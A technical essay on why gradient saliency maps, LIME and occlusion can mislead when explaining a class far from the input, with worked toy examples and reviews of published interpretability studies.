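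The Gaussian process classifier, which Baehrens and colleagues prefer, has a similar problem. Far from its training data, it gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5. An input at the outer edge of the negative class can therefore become "more positive" by moving away from all the data, including the positive examples. Baehrens and colleagues reply that these gradients are too short to do harm when one looks for the features with the largest gradients. That is a fair reply when comparing many inputs, as in the chemistry experiment, but it doesn't help someone looking at a single saliency map, because software usually scales a map to its own largest value.

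### Two classes on a line

A support vector machine with two training points is enough to see both problems. Put a point of the chosen class at 0 and a point of the rival class at 3, and let

$$f(x) = e^{-x^2} - e^{-(x-3)^2}.$$

The classifier assigns $x$ to the chosen class if $f(x)$ is positive, which happens exactly when $x$ is below 1.5. Suppose the input is at 6. The score there is about $-0.00012$, and the slope is

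$$f'(6) = -12e^{-36} + 6e^{-9} \approx +0.00074.$$

The slope is positive, so moving right raises the score, but the chosen class is on the left. The score stays negative however far right the input moves, and the only boundary is at 1.5. Extending the slope as a straight line wrongly predicts that the score will reach zero at $6 + 0.00012/0.00074$, or about 6.2.

Now divide the chosen class's bump by the sum of the two bumps. This gives a probability,

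$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2}}{e^{-x^2} + e^{-(x-3)^2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{6x-9}},$$

which is above one half exactly when $f$ is positive. The classifier's decisions have not changed for any input, but the slope at 6 has.

| Score at $x = 6$ | Value | Slope | Direction | Predicted boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | −0.00012 | +0.00074 | away from the class | 6.17 |
| Probability | 2 × 10⁻¹² | −1 × 10⁻¹¹ | toward the class | about −44 billion |
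| Log-odds | −27 | −6 | toward the class | 1.5 |

The gradient of $f$ points in the wrong direction. The gradient of the probability points in the right direction but is too small, because of the same factor $p_c$ that shrinks softmax gradients for an unlikely class. Anyone who took its size literally would conclude that the input's position hardly matters. Rescaling can correct the size if the computer stores the gradient with enough precision, but it cannot correct a wrong sign.

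The log-odds, $9 - 6x$, give the correct direction and boundary here because they are linear, which requires the two bumps to have the same width. If the rival's bump is twice as wide, the gradient of the log-odds at 6 still points left, but extrapolating linearly from there puts the boundary at 2.8 instead of 1. If the chosen class's bump is twice as wide, it is higher than the rival's beyond 6, so the classifier also assigns that region to the chosen class. The gradient at 5 then points right, which correctly leads to that region but away from the class's only training point.

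### Smoothing the classifier

Baehrens and colleagues had a remedy for classifiers like the support vector machine. They build a copy of the classifier, called a Parzen window estimator, and take the gradient of the copy. Each training point gets a bell curve $k_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$, and the copy's probability for class $c$ is the share of the total height that comes from the points the classifier assigns to $c$:

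$$\hat p(c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in I_c} k_\sigma(x - x_i)}{\sum_i k_\sigma(x - x_i)}$$

For the two points on the line, this formula gives log-odds of $(9 - 6x)/2\sigma^2$. A width of about 0.7 reproduces the probability in the table. Increasing the width to 3 leaves the boundary at 1.5 but raises the absolute slope at 6 from about $10^{-11}$ to 0.05. Widening the curves therefore corrects the size of the gradient, once taking a share of the total has corrected its direction.

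When there are more than two points, widening too far can make some vectors point the wrong way. In one two-dimensional example, the width that best reproduced the support vector machine's labels was 0.00069, and it gave zero vectors everywhere except at the class boundaries. At a width of 0.1, the vectors inside each region also pointed to the other class. At 1.0, some of them pointed the wrong way. Baehrens and colleagues think the middle width may be more useful in practice because its vectors lead to the other class, even though the narrowest width matches the classifier most accurately.

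Baehrens and colleagues also moved handwritten twos and eights in equal steps along each digit's explanation vector, without recomputing it. The vectors came from a support vector machine that separated the two classes. Some twos acquired the missing strokes of an eight, but some eights never became twos. The researchers say this was probably because those eights were deep inside the cloud of eights. On new digits, several twos didn't lead directly to eights either. These results are pictures of individual digits, not a measured success rate, but they are an early sign that a gradient works less well for an input deep inside its own class. The researchers hoped to work later on global methods, such as ones based on the distance to the boundary.

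### From a correct slope to a wrong forecast

None of these failures involves an error in computing the gradient. A gradient is exact at the input, in the sense that it gives the true rate of change for an infinitely small step. Reaching another class takes a step of some length, and over that length the slope can change. If $L$ is the largest curvature of a smooth score along the way, a step $v$ satisfies

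$$\big| f(x+v) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)^\top v \big| \le \tfrac{L}{2}\|v\|^2 .$$

The possible error in a straight-line forecast grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance. On the line, the curvature reaches about 2 and the boundary is 4.5 away, so the bound on the error is about 20. The score always stays between −1 and 1, so a bound that large gives no useful guarantee about the forecast at that distance.

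The same inequality shows when the gradient can be trusted to point the right way. Suppose the score $f(x)$ is negative and the nearest point of the chosen class's boundary, where the score is zero, is at $x + v$, a distance $d$ away. Then

$$\nabla f(x)^\top v \;\ge\; |f(x)| - \tfrac{L}{2} d^2 .$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the gradient points at least partly toward the boundary. An input at 2.5 on the line has a score of −0.78, and the curvature term is at most 0.41, so the gradient has to point left. At 6, the score is −0.0001 and the curvature term is about 20, so the gradient's direction is not guaranteed. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The guarantee is lost when the boundary is far away and the score curves along the way. A very low score alone doesn't remove it, because a large gap in score over a short distance forces the slope to be steep.

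Many networks don't bend smoothly. They are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and this makes the whole network exactly linear within each of many regions, with abrupt changes of slope at the borders. Inside a region, the boundary between two classes is easy to write down. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) does so with the region's gradients and offsets, and its formula for the distance to a linear boundary gives

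$$\frac{|z_c(x) - z_r(x)|}{\|\nabla z_c(x) - \nabla z_r(x)\|}$$

for the chosen class $c$ and a rival class $r$. If the logits differ by 6 and the difference between the gradients has length 3, the boundary should be 2 away. But this is where the boundary would be if the region went on forever. If the region ends after a distance of 0.1, the network may have no boundary there.

Take the score

$$f(x) = -1 + \max(0, 2-x) + 0.1\max(0, x-3) - 0.1\max(0, x-7).$$

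At an input of 6, the score is −0.7 and its slope is 0.1, so linear extrapolation predicts that the score will reach zero at 13. The slope is constant from 3 to 7, but the score then levels off at −0.6. It reaches zero only at 1, in the opposite direction. The second derivative at 6 is zero, so checking it would not reveal the error.

The same limit appears in Han and colleagues' account, where a gradient matches the classifier's slopes only on copies of the input with almost no noise. SmoothGrad uses more noise. An exact calculation for the two bumps on the line shows that its average slope at 6 stays positive until the standard deviation of the noise exceeds about 4.4, nearly the full distance of 4.5 to the boundary. A wider neighborhood therefore gives the right direction only once many of the noisy copies belong to the chosen class, and that much noise might reduce a photograph to static.

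Han and colleagues also found that which method looks best depends on the choice of neighborhood. They trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, and for 100 test cases they altered the features that each method ranked lowest. With the same network and test cases, gradients and SmoothGrad did best when the researchers added random noise to the features, while LIME, occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best when the researchers replaced the features with zeros. Neither test moves an input to a chosen class, so a good result doesn't show that a method can find one.

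Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient can be uninformative. Given any smooth function and a finite sample of other inputs, they can edit the function in a tiny area around $x_0$ to give it any gradient there, without changing its value at the sampled inputs. Decision trees are a simpler case. Their output is piecewise constant, so the gradient is zero for every class at almost every input and shows only that the input isn't exactly at a point where the output jumps.

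### Is the gradient right and the question wrong?

A defender of gradients can accept all of this and reply that the gradient still correctly describes the effect of small changes to the input. The best support for this reply comes from Potyka and colleagues. They require an attribution to predict the effect of a small step with an error that shrinks faster than the step, and they prove that the gradient is the only attribution that does so for a differentiable classifier.

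They also point out that if a feature's effect changes direction, no single attribution can have the right sign at every distance. In their example, the probability of an anomaly depends on the square of a measurement. Raising the measurement from −0.5 to 0 lowers the probability from 0.56 to 0.5, and raising it further to 1 increases the probability to 0.73. They think averaging over the range would not help much, because it would suggest a steady effect where there is none.

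The two bumps have the same difficulty. As the input moves left from 6 toward the chosen class, $f$ falls from nearly 0 to nearly −1 at the center of the rival class, then rises again. A negative attribution would point to the class but misdescribe the first three units of the move, while a positive attribution would describe the first steps correctly but point away from the class. To this extent the defender is right, and a better method of computing the local slope of $f$ would not help.

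It is still reasonable to ask how to get from 6 into the chosen class, and the classifier determines a definite answer, which is to move left past 1.5. The mistake is to present the local slope as that answer, for example by coloring a feature as "evidence for" the class without saying that this holds only for tiny changes.

Whether the gradient points toward the class also depends on the choice of score. The function $f$ and the log-odds $9 - 6x$ produce the same decision for every input, but the log-odds rise steadily from $x = 6$ to the chosen class, so their local slope points toward it. Some failures of direction therefore come from the score rather than the decision, and it's worth checking for this before giving up on the gradient. For a deep network, there is usually no known score that rises steadily toward the class.

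### Small steps that do reach the class

An attacker can make a classifier label a photograph of a dog as "cat" by changing the photograph slightly along the gradient for "cat". Such targeted adversarial examples seem to contradict the argument, because they suggest that the gradient works even for classes the input doesn't resemble.

Small changes can have this much effect because there are so many pixels. A color image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the attacker may change each number by up to $8/255$, or about 0.03, which is the usual limit for this dataset. Write $w_i$ for the slope of the difference between the "cat" and "dog" logits at the $i$-th number. If the attacker moves every number in its helpful direction, the difference changes by roughly

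$$\frac{8}{255} \sum_{i=1}^{3072} |w_i| .$$

With an average slope of only 0.1, this comes to 9.6 logits, enough to close a gap of 6. Attackers often take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each, since a single linear estimate may fail even at this distance.

Adversarial examples are consistent with the argument about distance, because the dog photograph was already close to the classifier's "cat" region in input space. The inequality above favors the gradient in this case, since a large gap in score over a short distance requires a steep slope.

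Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a reason why a class's region can lie so close to images that don't resemble the class. They study the set of all images to which a network gives a class more than 90% probability. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient of the class's log-probability until the image passes that threshold. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, they estimate that the samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible independent directions, while the real images of a class varied in only about 10 to 20, depending on the measure. Because the region extends in nearly every direction, it comes close to almost any image.

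The figure of 3,060 partly reflects the method, since samples that start as noise and stop at the first success still vary much as noise does. But the fact that so many noise images can qualify is a property of the network. Salvatore and colleagues found further evidence of this when they repeated the procedure with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The region for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the region for a photo of a bedroom.

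They also work out a toy model in which the region is an ellipsoid and the input is a random point. As the ellipsoid grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072, the average squared distance to it falls from about 500 to about 50. This supports the trend but doesn't fully explain how close real adversarial examples are. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while changing each of an image's 3,072 numbers by $8/255$ moves it by only about 1.7.

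A gradient can pass the membership test and still be no use to someone reading a saliency map. For the dog photograph, the map for "cat" may correctly mark the changes that would make the network predict "cat", but those changes may be a faint pattern over the whole picture that no person would connect with cats. The map is then a good explanation of how to make this network predict "cat", but probably not of which cat features the network fails to detect in the photograph.

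### Do gradients mark the features that matter?

Even for the predicted class, there is evidence that the largest gradients often fall on pixels that are not the most informative. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) ranked each image's pixels by gradient size. They made one dataset with only the highest-ranked pixels and another with only the lowest-ranked, then trained a new network on each and compared their accuracy. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the network trained on the highest-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

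For simple networks on photographs of house numbers, ranking pixels by gradient did better than ranking them at random. On pictures of clothing, a simple network's gradient ranking mostly did no better than a random one. For deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the gradient ranking did worse than random whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest.

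Real photographs aren't labeled with the features a network uses, so Shah and colleagues built a dataset where they knew those features. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed square pattern that carries no information. Their networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern hardly ever changed a prediction. But the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit on top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

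They call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. For a simplified version of the dataset, they prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can have gradients of equal size in every block that ever contains the signal, and zero gradients in all other blocks.

Shah and colleagues treat leakage as a failure, which it is if the map should show what the network relied on in this image. But the map correctly describes what small changes would do, because adding a little signal to an empty block would change the score. It may even suit a question about the other class, since it marks where evidence for that class could go. Their theorem also covers the other class, because with two classes and one score between them, the gradients for both classes have the same pattern and differ only in sign and overall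 size. Their experiments on photographs, however, used the gradient for the predicted class, and it's hard to say how far the results carry over to a class with a very low probability.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

The results were much better for robust networks, which learn from adversarial examples. At each training step, an attack algorithm searches for the small change to an image that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the altered image. Robust networks' gradients passed Shah and colleagues' retraining test on all four image sets, and training against stronger attacks widened the gap between high-ranked and low-ranked pixels. In the block images, the gradients highlighted the digit and left out the square pattern.

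One explanation is that if a network's output barely reacts to changes that make an image unrealistic, its gradient is small in those directions and lies mostly along realistic changes. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on this earlier result from Srinivas and colleagues when it uses robust networks to turn an image into a counterfactual. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) adds that the connection between robustness and understandable gradients goes both ways, since training a network to have gradients that make sense to people can also make it more robust. Günther and colleagues see a link to their own theory, in which gradients become informative for functions with gentle slopes and little curvature.

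Another argument for robust networks is less convincing. Srinivas and Fleuret found that adding the same function to every logit of an ordinary classifier alters the logit gradients but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Starting from this finding, *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) suggests that robust classifiers resist such changes because the attacks used in training depend on the gradients. But an attack that follows the gradient of the usual loss depends only on the probabilities, so it would find the same adversarial examples. Robust training may well improve a logit gradient in practice, but it doesn't rule out this alteration.

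Robustness has mixed effects on gradient explanations of a far class. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust networks typically give images they classify correctly a probability of 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks. This leaves more probability for the other classes and makes vanishing gradients less of a problem. However, if no change up to a certain size alters the network's classification of the dog photograph, "cat" must be further away than that. The gradient is more likely to show cat-like features, but it has to be extrapolated over a longer distance.

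Robust training also does not make the inputs a network assigns to a class match those a person would. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found, as they had predicted, that the region of inputs assigned to a class had fewer dimensions in the more robust networks. Even in the most robust networks, most of these regions had far more dimensions than the real images do. Samples started to look right to people only for the few classes with the fewest dimensions.

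## Why LIME and occlusion can mislead far from the class

LIME and occlusion make finite changes to the input, such as graying out a dog's head, so unlike a gradient, they can detect effects beyond a region where the score is flat. But neither method uses the chosen class to decide which changes to try, so if the input is far from that class, all of the changes may fail to reach it.

### How LIME builds an explanation

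Ribeiro and colleagues wanted LIME to explain predictions in terms that people understand, whatever features the classifier uses internally. Those terms are words for a text and superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels) for an image. LIME represents the original image as a list of 1s, with one entry per patch, and changes an entry to 0 when it grays out that patch.

LIME makes an altered copy by randomly selecting how many patches to keep and then which ones. It runs the classifier on the copy and records the probability of the chosen class.

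Copies that are closer to the original count for more. The weight of a copy $z$ of the input $x$ is

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$, the bandwidth, controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. Ribeiro and colleagues use straight-line distance for images and cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors, for text.

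LIME then fits a linear model to the recorded probabilities. If $z'$ is a copy's list of ones and zeros, LIME looks for the coefficients $w$ that minimize

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2,$$

with at most $K$ of them different from zero. Trying every set of $K$ patches would take too long, so LIME chooses the patches with Lasso, a regression method that favors models with few nonzero coefficients, and then fits their coefficients by least squares. These coefficients are the explanation. A positive one means that the class tends to be more probable in copies that keep the patch. For the guitar photograph, $K$ was 10.

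Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. If a classifier labels sepia-toned images "retro", no selection of patches can explain why, because the tone doesn't belong to any one patch. And if the classifier is highly nonlinear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing the result to the user.

"Why Should I Trust You?": Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier notes that gradients, like LIME, describe a model's local behavior, but that their coefficients are hard to interpret for confident predictions, where the gradient is near zero. The paper also compares LIME with a method from Baehrens and colleagues, which approximates the classifier with Parzen windows and takes the gradient of that approximation. The classifiers tested used at most ten words for any one review, so the researchers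 knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of these words on average. The Parzen gradients found far fewer, probably because the approximation was poor. The test concerned explanations of the model's own predictions, and the paper doesn't discuss classes that are far from the input.

### Neighborhoods that are too narrow or too wide

LIME's coefficients will be close to zero if every copy with non-negligible weight gets nearly the same probability for the chosen class, which can easily happen when the class is unlikely. For example, the probability of "cat" might stay between 0.2% and 0.3% whichever patches of a dog photograph LIME covers. With a decision tree, the probabilities can be exactly equal, which makes the coefficients exactly zero.

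A map of zeros, like a zero gradient, can be locally correct without showing how to reach the class. If the coefficients are tiny but not zero, rescaling the map can hide that there was almost nothing to explain.

Measures of fit don't always reveal the problem either. If no copy gets a probability above 0.3%, a surrogate that always predicts zero has a mean squared error below 0.00001, even though it explains nothing. $R^2$ is safer because it compares the surrogate's error with the variation in the classifier's scores, so a constant surrogate gets no more than zero.

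If the neighborhood is widened until some copies belong to the chosen class, the linear model may describe a general trend that doesn't apply to this input. Suppose a bank's classifier uses an applicant's income and savings, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It approves anyone with an income above 0.5, and anyone with an income above 0.3 and savings above 0.8. It refuses an applicant with an income of 0.35 and savings of 0.75. The smallest change that would get this applicant approved is to raise savings by just over 0.05, whereas income alone would have to rise by just over 0.15.

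We can fit a linear model to this classifier by drawing applicants uniformly from a square and scoring approvals 1 and refusals 0. This is simpler than LIME because it leaves out the distance weights, and the coefficients have exact values.

| Applicants drawn from | Income coefficient | Savings coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.04 of the applicant on each feature | 0 | 0 |
| Within 0.1 of the applicant on each feature | 1.4 | 4.2 |
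| The whole range | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The narrowest square contains no approved applicants, so both coefficients are zero. The fit in the middle square correctly gives savings more importance than income. In the fit to the whole range, income matters more than seven times as much as savings. This fairly describes how the bank treats applicants in general, but following it would lead this applicant to take the longer route.

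The middle square works only because this applicant is close to the boundary. A square of the same size around an applicant with an income of 0.1 and savings of 0.1 would again contain only refusals. That applicant is 0.4 away from approval, and any square large enough to include approvals would cover much of the range.

For images and text, widening the neighborhood has another problem, because LIME only removes parts of the input. Removing more of the dog photograph leaves fewer patches of dog on a gray background, which moves the copies further from the photograph but doesn't add a cat's ears or whiskers.

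Removing parts of the photograph can still show what counts against a class, as it did when covering the dog's head raised the probability of "cat". But LIME and occlusion can't use removal to detect the effect of cat features that the photograph lacks.

### When several features are missing

Some classes require a combination of features, in the way that a loan application may need both a payslip and a bank statement. Let the score for the chosen class be

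$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1.5),$$

where each feature is 0 if it is absent and 1 if it is present. The input is $(0,0)$. Changing either feature to 1 leaves the score at 0, and so does any tiny change, which means that the gradient is zero too. Changing both features gives a score of 0.5.

A method that changes one feature at a time would give both features an attribution of 0 for this input. If the input is $(1,0)$ instead, adding the second feature raises the score to 0.5, so its attribution goes from 0 to 0.5 just because the first feature is now present. The gradient is still zero at $(1,0)$, because the score doesn't start to rise until $x_2$ passes 0.5. A change of realistic size therefore has an effect here that the gradient doesn't show.

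Occlusion works better when the features are present. At $(1,1)$, removing either feature lowers the score from 0.5 to 0, so occlusion correctly identifies both as necessary, although it assigns 0.5 to each and the attributions therefore sum to twice the score. The features are usually present when someone asks about the predicted class. For a class that the input doesn't resemble, several features may be missing at once, so that no single change affects the score.

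Removing one word at a time can also fail for the predicted class. In the test with known words, Ribeiro and colleagues included a greedy method that repeatedly removed the word contributing most to the prediction. It did about as well as the Parzen gradients on logistic regression but substantially worse on decision trees, where changing one word often didn't affect the prediction.

Occlusion could cover patches in groups, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. An image with 50 patches has 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and more than two million groups of five. Covering patches in groups also doesn't add anything the image lacks.

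LIME has an advantage here because it changes several features together. If it could switch the two missing features on as well as off, a linear model with an intercept, fitted to all four combinations with equal weight, would give each feature a coefficient of 0.25. The coefficients correctly show that both features help, but wrongly suggest that each would help alone.

Distance weights can remove this advantage. If the squared distance is the number of changed features, the combinations with one change have a weight of $a = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$ each, and the combination with two changes has a weight of $a^2$. Each coefficient is then

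$$0.5 \cdot \frac{a}{1+a}.$$

This is about 0.13 at a bandwidth of 1 but about 0.00000006 at a bandwidth of 0.25, because the only combination that reaches the class then has almost no weight.

Longer combinations are hard to find even with equal weights. If the class requires ten missing features together, about one random copy in 1,024 has all ten. With 1,000 random copies, there is a 38% chance that none has all ten, and LIME would then report zero for all ten features. In ordinary images and texts, LIME can't find such combinations at all, because it never adds a patch or word.

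### Moving the neighborhood to the boundary

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, showed LIME following a global trend in half-moons, a two-dimensional dataset of 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and used LIME to explain its predictions for three points in different places. LIME's linear model predicts a probability of 0.5 along a line, so they could compare this line with the forest's boundary near each point.

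The three lines had similar slopes, even though the forest's boundary ran in different directions near the three points. The researchers had expected much steeper lines. For one point, the line sloped upward, while the nearest part of the boundary sloped downward.

Laugel and colleagues attribute this to how LIME samples numerical tabular data. They say it draws samples from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, regardless of the input, and only afterward weights them by their distance from the input. Features that matter everywhere can then hide features that matter only near the input. In a decision tree, for example, a feature near the root affects predictions across the dataset, while one near the leaves matters only in a small region.

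To measure the problem, they defined the local fidelity of a surrogate $s_x$ to a classifier $b$ as

$$\mathrm{LocalFid}(x, s_x) = \mathrm{Acc}_{x_i \in \mathcal{V}_x}\big(b(x_i),\, s_x(x_i)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{V}_x$ is a ball around $x$ and the points $x_i$ are drawn uniformly from it. They expressed the ball's radius as a fraction of the distance from $x$ to the furthest point in the dataset. For $\mathrm{Acc}$ they used AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random point of one class above a random point of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the three half-moons points, LIME's fidelity was clearly lower in small balls than in large ones, so its supposedly local model described the classifier better at a distance.

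Their alternative first looks for the boundary by generating random points in a growing sphere around the input until the classifier labels one differently. It then draws points uniformly from a ball around that boundary point, labels them with the classifier and fits the surrogate to them. These points are therefore likely to include both classes.

For the refused applicant, the nearest boundary point is at an income of 0.35 and savings of 0.8. The square that reached only 0.04 in each direction found nothing around the applicant, but a square of that size around the boundary point gives savings a coefficient of about 19 and income a coefficient of zero. The method would also handle the two missing features. If the class begins wherever $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1.5, the nearest boundary point to $(0,0)$ is $(0.75, 0.75)$, and a surrogate fitted there gives both features equal positive coefficients.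 This assumes that the features can take values between 0 and 1, but a document or a word can only be present or absent.

Laugel and colleagues compared their method with standard LIME and with a version with a narrower bandwidth, tuned for each dataset. Besides half-moons, they used data on breast cancer, credit card defaults, tennis matches and the popularity of online news.

| Dataset | LIME | LIME, narrower bandwidth | Centered on the boundary |
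|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The radius of the evaluation ball is unclear for half-moons, because the text gives 0.2 and the table's caption gives 0.05. Both give 0.05 for the four real datasets.

The reported gain of 0.08 to 0.18 over LIME is correct for the standard version. On half-moons, however, narrowing LIME's bandwidth worked almost as well as moving the neighborhood. On the real datasets, the narrower bandwidth helped very little and made the result on tennis slightly worse. The case for sampling at the boundary therefore rests mainly on the real data, where the gains over the tuned version were 0.09 to 0.15.

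These scores are less informative for inputs far from the boundary. The evaluation ball is centered on the input, and AUC is undefined if every point in the ball has the same label. A radius of 0.05 is often too small to reach the other class from an input deep inside its own class's region. Laugel and colleagues mention radii too small to reach the boundary as a problem for later work.

Unlike most revisions of LIME, their method addresses distance from a class. With more than two classes, however, the search has to continue until the classifier predicts the chosen class, not just any different label, so it may have to go much further.

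Random search also becomes inefficient when the input has many features. Suppose the class boundary is flat and lies at a distance of 1 from the input. With 10,000 random directions in a space of 30 features, the best direction typically reaches the boundary at a distance of about 1.6. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is about 14. The search would then find a point in the class much farther away than the nearest one, and that point would probably look like the original image with heavy noise added.

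### Is one boundary point enough?

Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the 2018 paper, reconsidered the method in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021). They credit the method with stating clearly which part of the boundary is relevant, but point out that one boundary point may not be enough and that it's unclear how large the ball around it should be.

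The loan example shows why one point can be too few. The surrogate at the nearest boundary point gives income a coefficient of zero, yet the applicant could also get approval by raising income by 0.15. An applicant who expects a pay rise but can't save more would need to know that. To find both routes, the method would have to sample the boundary in several directions.

Poyiadzi and colleagues discuss an alternative called LORE that explores more of the boundary. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects candidate inputs, to generate some neighbors with the input's label and some without it. They think LORE still leaves it unclear what counts as local. Another method, PALEX, makes copies of the input and replaces random subsets of their features with values from the dataset. This could help when a class depends on several features together, because a copy can receive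 several at once, but the method doesn't target any particular class.

Poyiadzi and colleagues plotted the neighborhoods of several methods for one half-moons input and one neural network, and the neighborhoods looked very different. They write that LIME draws its copies from a normal distribution centered on the input, whereas Laugel and colleagues wrote that the distribution does not depend on where the input is. This matters because copies centered on the input may never reach a distant class, which copies drawn from the whole dataset may include by chance.

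Poyiadzi and colleagues conclude that researchers have proposed explanation methods before defining the problem those methods are meant to solve. A customer refused credit may want to know how successful applicants differ, while a regulator may be looking for discrimination, so the same neighborhood may not suit both.

### Making LIME more local

Several later methods improve LIME's fit or stability without bringing it closer to the chosen class. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) showed that shrinking the bandwidth can make all of LIME's coefficients zero, even though a narrower neighborhood should be easier to describe with a straight line. This happened at a bandwidth of 0.1 when they explained a random forest's prediction on a wine dataset. Almost all the weight had settled on the original input, and a single point can't show how the score varies.

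So a LIME explanation can be empty because the classifier's score is flat around the input, or because LIME gave almost no weight to the copies that would show the score changing. The user can't tell which from the coefficients alone.

s-LIME fixes this by drawing new copies at a distance that matches the bandwidth and weighting them all equally. It fades image patches partly toward black instead of removing them. If the score is smooth, the coefficients approach the gradient with respect to this fading as the bandwidth goes to zero. Gaudel and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficients still become zero for a piecewise-constant classifier such as a random forest, and they recommend a larger bandwidth or a surrogate made of rules in that case. The method can't be applied to text because a word can't be partly present.

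The fit, measured by $R^2$, improved considerably for smooth classifiers but barely changed for random forests. For a neural network on CIFAR-10, the best average $R^2$ rose from 0.55 with LIME to 0.84 with s-LIME. For logistic regression on Compas, a dataset about criminal defendants, it rose from 0.42 to 1.00. These scores aren't directly comparable, because each method chooses its own neighborhood and a smaller one is easier to fit. A stronger result is that on Compas, the share of truly important features found by the explanation rose from 0.52 to 1.00.

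s-LIME doesn't help when the class is far away. As its bandwidth shrinks, its explanation approaches the gradient, which reflects only how the score behaves very near the input. For the score with two missing features, s-LIME with a small bandwidth would correctly assign zero to both.

*Glime* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) found that LIME's image samples are not local. When ImageNet images are treated as vectors of pixel values, a typical altered copy was about 0.7 times the original's length away from the original. This is expected because if LIME blacks out a random half of the image, it removes about half of the squared length, and the distance is the square root of one half, or about 0.71, times the original length. The copies are therefore far from the original photograph, but in the direction of a blank image rather than toward "cat".

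Tan and colleagues also show why the weights make LIME unstable. In the version they describe, LIME removes each patch with probability 1/2. With 20 patches and a bandwidth of 0.25, a copy missing half its patches has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Even a copy missing only one patch has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and only about one copy in 50,000 is missing one patch or none. LIME's standard settings include a penalty on large coefficients. With weights this small, the penalty dominates the fit and pushes the coefficients toward zero, even for a class that the image clearly belongs to.

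The severity depends on the sampling scheme and the distance measure, which differ between descriptions of LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues first choose at random how many patches to keep, so about one copy in ten would lose at most one of 20 patches. The distance measure matters even more. With cosine distance on the lists of ones and zeros, a copy missing half its patches would have a weight of about 0.25 at the same bandwidth.

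GLIME draws more of the copies that would have had high weights, then counts all copies equally. One version, GLIME-Binomial, converges to the same result as LIME with far fewer samples. Tan and colleagues tested both methods on one image from each of 100 ImageNet classes, comparing the 20 most important patches across ten random seeds. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of patches that two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. LIME reached only about 0.4 at the default bandwidth, even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME-Binomial gave stable explanations with 200 to 400.

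Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of removing patches, so its neighborhood doesn't depend on a replacement color. It had a higher $R^2$ than LIME, whose score was near zero at bandwidths of 0.25 and 0.5. This improves the local description, but it keeps the copies closer to the dog photograph, so any of them is even less likely to be classified as "cat".

Besides $R^2$, Tan and colleagues score local fidelity as $1/(1 + \text{MSE})$, where MSE is the mean squared error. For an unlikely class, an empty explanation would also get a nearly perfect score on this measure.

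### Making sure the class appears

Nanavati and Prasad (2023) point out in *CLIMAX* that LIME can assign feature scores for a class even when its altered copies of the input contain no information about that class, because a linear regression doesn't need examples of every class. CLIMAX replaces the regression with a classifier, which does need them.

CLIMAX makes copies of the input with normally distributed noise added, and increases the noise until every class appears among them. Some classes will still be rare, so it adds examples of them, either by repeating existing copies or by drawing new ones from a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the copies as a set of bell-shaped clusters. It can then discard the less useful copies to save computation. Finally, it fits a logistic regression that separates the chosen class from all the others combined.

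One variant of LIME fits a linear model to the log-odds of the class instead of its probability. Log-odds reflect proportional changes in probability, so this should help with unlikely classes even when no copy crosses the boundary. It can't help if the probability doesn't change at all, as with the two missing features.

Balancing was clearly needed on a breast tumor dataset. Repeating copies of the rarer class raised recall, averaged over the two classes, to 0.947, from 0.5 with ordinary sampling. A model would also get 0.5 by always predicting one class. Nanavati and Prasad also ran each explainer 20 times on ten inputs from each of four datasets and compared the five most important features between runs. CLIMAX was more consistent than LIME and two other LIME variants.

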